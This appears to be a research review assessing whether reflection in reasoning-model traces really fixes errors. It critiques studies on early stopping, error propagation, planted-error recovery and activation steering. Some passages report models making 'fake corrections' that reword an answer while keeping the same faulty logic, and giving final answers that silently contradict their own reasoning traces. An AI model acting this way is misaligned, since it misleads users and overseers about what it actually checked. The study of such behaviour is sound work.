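The "under 2%" figure makes reflection look less useful than it was, because most first answers were right and left no error to correct. The extraction prompt also had gpt-oss-120b record every restatement of an answer. If a model writes "the total is 408" and then "so the answer is 408", the second statement counts as a confirmatory reflection, even though the model may not have checked anything in between.

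The gains also varied by problem set. Qwen3-8B rose from 92.2% to 97.4% on MATH-500, which removes two-thirds of its errors, but only from 81.7% to 82.1% on AIME 2024. Some of the MATH-500 gain may come from correct first answers that the extractor misread. When people checked 426 extracted candidates, they judged about 94% of the extractions correct. The other 6% is not much smaller than the 7.8% of first answers on MATH-500 that were counted as wrong.

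#### Stopping at the first answer

A more direct test is to remove the text after the first candidate answer. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers while Qwen3-8B was writing, and ended the reasoning at the first one. This cut token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

Removing the reflection after the first candidate answer lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, which raised the share of wrong answers by a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.1%. On MATH-500, that share more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Some of the loss may come from the detector stopping the model at a line that wasn't really an answer. Still, if the reflection did nothing to improve answers, removing it should have barely changed accuracy.

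In a less aggressive version, a second small model read only the question and decided whether to stop at the first candidate answer or the third. This saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

#### Corrections made before any answer

Suppose a model multiplying 17 by 24 writes 17 × 4 = 58, then "wait, that's 68", and gets 408. Kang and colleagues would record a correct first answer and no correction, because the model fixed the slip before giving any candidate answer. Their "first try" can contain any number of abandoned attempts, as long as none reached an answer.

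This is the main limit of the study, and it matters most for puzzles. A Sudoku has no candidate answer until the grid is full, so nearly all the backtracking that LR2Bench is meant to require would count here as ordinary reasoning. Solving puzzles could therefore still depend on backtracking, even though the study found that later text seldom changes an answer.

Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 6.9 candidate answers per response on MATH-500 but only 3.7 on the much harder AIME 2025. Kang and colleagues conclude that models reflect more on easy problems, where they need it less. But the first candidate also came later on hard problems, so the count may be lower there because the models did more of their checking before writing it.

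### What models learn from reflective traces

If most reflections only confirm an answer, why does training on long, reflective traces improve models so much? Kang and colleagues tested this by varying the amount of reflection in the training data. They took traces that ended in the correct answer and contained it more than six times, and made six shortened copies of each, cut at the first through sixth candidate answers. The model that had written the trace then completed each copy with a final answer.

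They used these traces to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each version of the training data had 28 million tokens. Because longer traces use more tokens per question, the version cut at the sixth candidate covered 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 for the version cut at the first.

Training on the more reflective data worked better, even with half as many questions. With traces from Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 4.05 points higher on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers added 2.65 points and later corrections added 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace that keeps going shows several ways to solve the same problem, and that this variety helps the model on new problems.

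Because these traces may have contained few corrections to learn from, the researchers ran a second experiment on about 6,000 problems, each of which had one trace with a successful correction and one that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of corrective traces from 0% to 100%. For Llama, the chance that a wrong candidate would be followed by a right one was 5.0% with no corrective traces and 5.3% with only corrective traces. For Qwen, it was 4.1% and 3.6%. Accuracy showed no trend either.

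Kumar and colleagues also saw little improvement from training on examples of good revisions, but reinforcement learning worked better. The failure may therefore be due more to learning from examples than to models being unable to learn to correct themselves.

The most relevant comparison for the "aha moment" is between models before and after reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this training raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. These results only partly support the sceptics. Both models had already learned from reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning does to a model that hasn't. Better first answers could also come from more corrections made before the model gives any candidate answer.

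### When a model solves the problem again

After reaching an answer, a reasoning model often starts over with a different method. In *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that these extra solutions tend to make things worse.

They compared the first complete solution in each trace with the later ones, leaving out cases where both were right. On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, solutions went from right to wrong in 13.0–21.2% of the remaining cases, went from wrong to right in 0.9–7.1%, and stayed wrong in 75.4–82.8%. The paper describes this last range as the chance that a wrong first solution stays wrong, but the denominator includes cases where the first solution was right. Without those cases, a wrong first solution stayed wrong 92–99% of the time, so the models corrected their mistakes even less often than the paper says.

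The claim that later solutions do harm is weaker. Jiang, Dong and colleagues also tested a rule for ending the reasoning early, which they present as a way to discard the later solutions. The rule regularly interrupts the model, asks for its answer 48 times using four different prompts, and stops the reasoning once the answers mostly agree. If the final answer otherwise follows the last solution, discarding the later ones should raise a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by about seven points, but the rule raised it by only 0.2. Across seven models and five benchmarks, the rule alone never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points, though it saved a lot of tokens. This suggests that what the models wrote after their answers had settled was mostly useless and not especially harmful.

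The results also conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 67.9% to 70.8% after its first candidate answer. For the same model and competition, Jiang, Dong and colleagues found almost three times as many spoiled answers as repaired ones. The two studies count different things, since a candidate answer can appear without a complete solution. The length limit may also matter, because Jiang, Dong and colleagues capped responses at 16,000 tokens. That would cut off some later solutions, since Qwen3-8B averaged about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025 in the early-stopping experiment by Kang and colleagues.

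#### Errors that lead to other errors

The "forest" describes how mistakes spread. A language model marks the errors in a trace, and another scores how likely each earlier error is to have caused a later one. Linking each error to its nearest likely cause gives a set of trees, where every root is a mistake that didn't come from an earlier one. The first solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME 2025 had 6.9 trees on average, with 7.1 errors each. Later solutions had 8.1 trees, with 8.4 errors each.

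Which error the model fixes seems to matter. When the researchers corrected the root error in a tree, the tree ended up with 42% as many errors as an uncorrected copy. When they corrected only an error further down, the uncorrected cause soon led to another mistake in 84% of cases. A model that writes "wait" and fixes the latest wrong number may therefore leave in place the error that caused it.

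The error counts are hard to believe, though. Multiplying the two averages gives about 49 errors in a typical first solution, yet Qwen3-8B answered 61% of these problems correctly. Either the model recovers from dozens of errors per problem, which would contradict the paper's claim that self-reflection removes very few of them, or many of the marked errors are harmless or not errors. People checked the links between errors and mostly agreed with the model's scores, but that doesn't show that the errors were real.

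#### Comparing a reflection with what the model could have written

The most interesting part of the paper for this topic is in an appendix, where Jiang, Dong and colleagues grade each spontaneous reflection against alternatives from the same point in the trace. They find a place where the model began to question its work, and go back to just before it. From there they do two things:

1. They let the same model continue several times, with a mild instruction that it may check and correct if needed. A judge picks the most complete continuation and turns it into a checklist of corrective actions. The completeness of the original reflection is the share of the checklist that it covers.
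2. They ask a stronger model for the shortest ordered series of steps that would fix the problem. The depth of the original reflection is the share of those steps that it completes, counting from the first and stopping at the first one it misses.

Suppose the trace contains 17 × 4 = 58 and the total 398. The checklist might have three actions: recompute 17 × 4, replace 58 with 68, and redo the addition. If the model wrote only "wait, 17 × 4 is 68", it would cover two of the three, so its completeness would be 67%.

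The design is clever because the alternatives start from the same text and, when scoring completeness, come from the same model. A low score therefore suggests that the model could have checked more thoroughly but didn't, which a comparison between different models can't show. In Qwen3-8B, the number of reflections fell by 62.5% between the first solution and the last, completeness by 68.2% and depth by 82.1%.

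However, the comparison is biased against the original reflection. The original is a single attempt, while the alternative is the best of several, which will usually beat one sample even if nothing is wrong with that sample. The alternatives also had an instruction that mentions checking. Neither problem explains why the scores fall in later solutions, but those solutions may have less left to check. Both scores grade the text of a reflection, so a high score doesn't mean that the answer improved.

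In another test, the researchers inserted a message saying there was an error and recorded how the model handled an early mistake. While it was still writing its first solution, the model corrected the mistake 67.1% of the time. In 32.4% of cases it made a fake correction, changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic. In later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and outright refusals to 31.1%, leaving under 5% for real corrections. The test measures feedback-driven correction, since the message tells the model that something is wrong. It is still useful evidence about traces, because fake and real corrections can both start with "wait".

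### Contradictions that stay in the trace

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) used 27 datasets to test eight language models on abductive reasoning, which means finding a plausible explanation for some evidence, as in a medical diagnosis or a detective story. For tasks that give all the evidence at the start, a judge model split each written chain of reasoning into steps and scored properties such as backtracking, uncertainty and unresolved contradictions.

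Unresolved contradictions were more common in chains that ended in a wrong answer, and the difference appeared in the first steps, before the model had settled on an explanation. Salimi and colleagues call this the earliest sign in the trace that an answer will be wrong. This measure identifies places where the model should have stopped and didn't, which a count of "wait" can't do.

Backtracking and expressions of doubt around the middle of the chain were also more common when the answer was wrong. Hard questions probably produce more backtracking and more errors, and the comparison was within each dataset rather than within each question, so it doesn't show that backtracking causes errors. Testing that would require sampling many chains for the same question and checking whether those with more backtracking did better or worse. The scores also depend on a judge whose accuracy Salimi and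 colleagues did not systematically test.

In one task, models received evidence over four to six turns and had to name the group behind a cyberattack after each turn. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model gave the same name every time. Only seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Changing answers more often didn't help by itself, since Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and was never right. The new evidence came from outside, so this isn't intrinsic reflection in either sense. The researchers had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini, so the results don't show how a reasoning model would handle the same evidence with its usual trace.

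### Right answers after wrong traces

In the examples so far, the trace contained more reflection than the answer needed, but it can also contain less. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reports many cases where a planted error stays in the trace, the trace reaches a wrong conclusion, and the model still gives the right answer.

In one of these, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The experimenters began the model's reasoning with 3 + 4 = 6, and the trace continued to 10 eggs and $20. In its answer to the user, the model wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, leaving nine eggs and $18. It did not mention the different figures in the trace.

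The researchers did this with GSM8K questions and four open-weight models: Qwen3-4B and three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The three R1-trained models gave a correct answer after a wrong trace in 55–78% of cases on GSM8K and 41–59% on the harder MATH-500 problems. A count of corrections in the trace would include none of these cases.

Without a planted error, a wrong trace led to a right answer on at most 1.9% of all questions. That share is low partly because most traces were right. Among the faulty traces on GSM8K, between 5% and 11% led to a right answer, depending on the model. This is still far below the rate for planted errors, but some gap is inevitable because a planted error can fall on a question that the model finds easy, whereas a natural error usually occurs on one that it finds hard.

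#### Memory or a second solution

A right answer after a wrong trace could mean that the model detected the error internally, remembered the answer from its training data, or ignored the trace and solved the problem again. The researchers tested the last two explanations. The table shows how often a right answer followed a wrong trace on GSM8K.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | R1 8B | R1 14B | R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
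| Planted error, then the model's own reasoning | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| The same, with new names and numbers in the question | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Answer has to begin "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Reasoning ends straight after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |

In the second row, GPT-5 rewrote the questions so that the answers changed. The models still recovered, which is fairly good evidence that they weren't repeating memorized answers.

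Solving the problem again is much harder to rule out. Hiding the question was meant to make the model depend on the faulty trace, but the trace can still contain everything needed for a fresh solution. In the duck example, it includes the 16 eggs, the three she eats, the four she uses for muffins, and the $2 price. The "Based on my thinking above" version doesn't prevent a fresh solution either, since the model can write those words and then do the sum correctly.

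The last row suggests that the model solved the problems afresh. When the reasoning ended right after the error, Qwen3-4B was right 80.5% of the time, so it could evidently work out most of these easy problems while writing the answer. A useful baseline would be how often each model solves the same questions with no trace. If that rate is about as high as the recovery rate, the recoveries can be explained without assuming that the model detected anything.

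#### The critique vector

The researchers favour internal detection, and they looked for it in the model's activations. For the same question, they recorded the average activations over the final answer in two runs. In one, the trace was right. In the other, it contained a planted error and reached a wrong conclusion. Both final answers were right. Averaged over many questions, the difference gives what they call the critique vector:

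critique vector = average of (activations after the wrong trace − activations after the right trace)

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this vector to its activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + α × critique vector

A positive α should make the model more critical, and a negative α less so.

One way to interpret such a vector is to see which words it makes more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, "Wait" and "however" ranked near the top, along with a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually". For Qwen3-4B, the top words included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". This is striking because the vector came from runs where the trace did not correct the error.

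Steering also changed accuracy. On GSM8K with planted errors, Qwen3-4B got 77% of the answers right without steering, almost 90% with α at 1, and just over 50% with α at −1. On ProcessBench, where models find the first wrong step in a solution, positive steering raised overall accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points, depending on the model, and negative steering lowered it. Adding the model's representation of the word "wrong" instead had small and inconsistent effects. But in some cases, positive steering also led Qwen3-4B to reject more correct solutions, so part of the effect may be a greater tendency to object.

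The evidence from the ordinary benchmarks is weak. Positive steering raised AIME scores by at most two problems out of 30 and slightly lowered two of the scores on GSM8K and MATH-500. Negative steering lowered AIME scores by up to three problems. Qwen3-4B scored 57.7% on GSM8K without steering, although it had scored 96% on the same benchmark in the paper's earlier test, so its rise to 62.9% with steering is hard to interpret.

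It is also unclear whether the vector represents detecting an error. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of run apart almost perfectly, but one kind always followed a corrupted trace, so the classifier might have detected only the corruption. To check this, the researchers applied it to runs where the trace was corrupted and the answer was also wrong. It labelled 64–68% of them as successful recoveries. The paper compares this with a chance rate of 50%, but a classifier that responded only to recovery should label almost none of them that way, so this one was probably responding to both recovery and corruption.

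A new classifier, trained only on corrupted traces, could still distinguish right final answers from wrong ones quite well. This is better evidence, because both groups had the same kind of planted error. But the activations came from the final answer, where right answers disagreed with the trace and wrong ones repeated it. The classifier may have relied on that disagreement, which would exist whether the model had detected the error or had solved the problem again.

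### Changing the answer without writing anything

A model can also change its answer without generating any text. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its activations through the same few layers repeatedly. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so it can produce an answer after any pass. Cui and Ye ran it for 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions and recorded which option it favoured after each pass.

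Asked what starfish are, if they aren't fish, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a backtrack whenever the model favoured one option for at least three passes in a row, later favoured another for at least three, and ended on that one. This happened in 32% of cases. The option it gave up was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and 52% of backtracks ended on the right answer.

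That success rate is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but nearly half of the backtracks still ended on a wrong answer. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher when the model backtracked. If this means 34 percentage points, the model would have been right only 18% of the time when it didn't backtrack, which is worse than guessing. The 34% is more likely a relative increase, from about 39% to 52%.

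It's debatable whether this is reflection. The measurements show that the model's top-ranked option changed, but not that the model checked the earlier one. They would look the same if evidence for each option built up gradually and the right one overtook the rest. The definition also sets no minimum probability for a choice, so an option could count with a tiny lead over three others. Cui and Ye tested only one small model, which works differently from models that write out their reasoning.

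### What a count of "wait" measures

The multiplication from earlier shows how little a correction marker reveals by itself:

| What the model writes for 17 × 24 | Times it writes "wait" | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "17 × 4 is 58. Wait, 68. So the total is 408." | 1 | Prevents an error |
| "The total is 408. Wait, let me check. Yes, 408." | 1 | None |
| "The total is 398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68. So 408." | 1 | Repairs an error |
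| "The total is 408. Wait, 17 × 4 is 58. So 398." | 1 | Spoils a right answer |
| The trace ends with 398, but the final answer is 408 | 0 | Repairs an error |

Counting markers is an easy way to measure how often a model expresses doubt in its trace. Tsui used such counts to compare training datasets, and a developer could use them to see whether a new version of a model has started to double-check everything. Comparing different models this way is riskier, since one may write "Wait" where another writes "Actually".

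Counting words like "wait" can't show whether there was an error to find, whether the model found it, or whether the answer changed as a result. Comparing the candidate answers before and after each "wait" shows whether the answer changed, but only once the model has proposed one. Assessing earlier reflection requires checking the intermediate steps, as FINEREASON does with partly solved puzzles.

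Even a change from wrong to right doesn't prove that the reflection caused it, because the model might have reached the right answer anyway. To test that, an experimenter could go back to just before the model wrote "wait" and sample many continuations, half of them with the reflection blocked. The block would have to cover all of the checking, since a model that can't write "wait" may write "hold on" and make the same correction.
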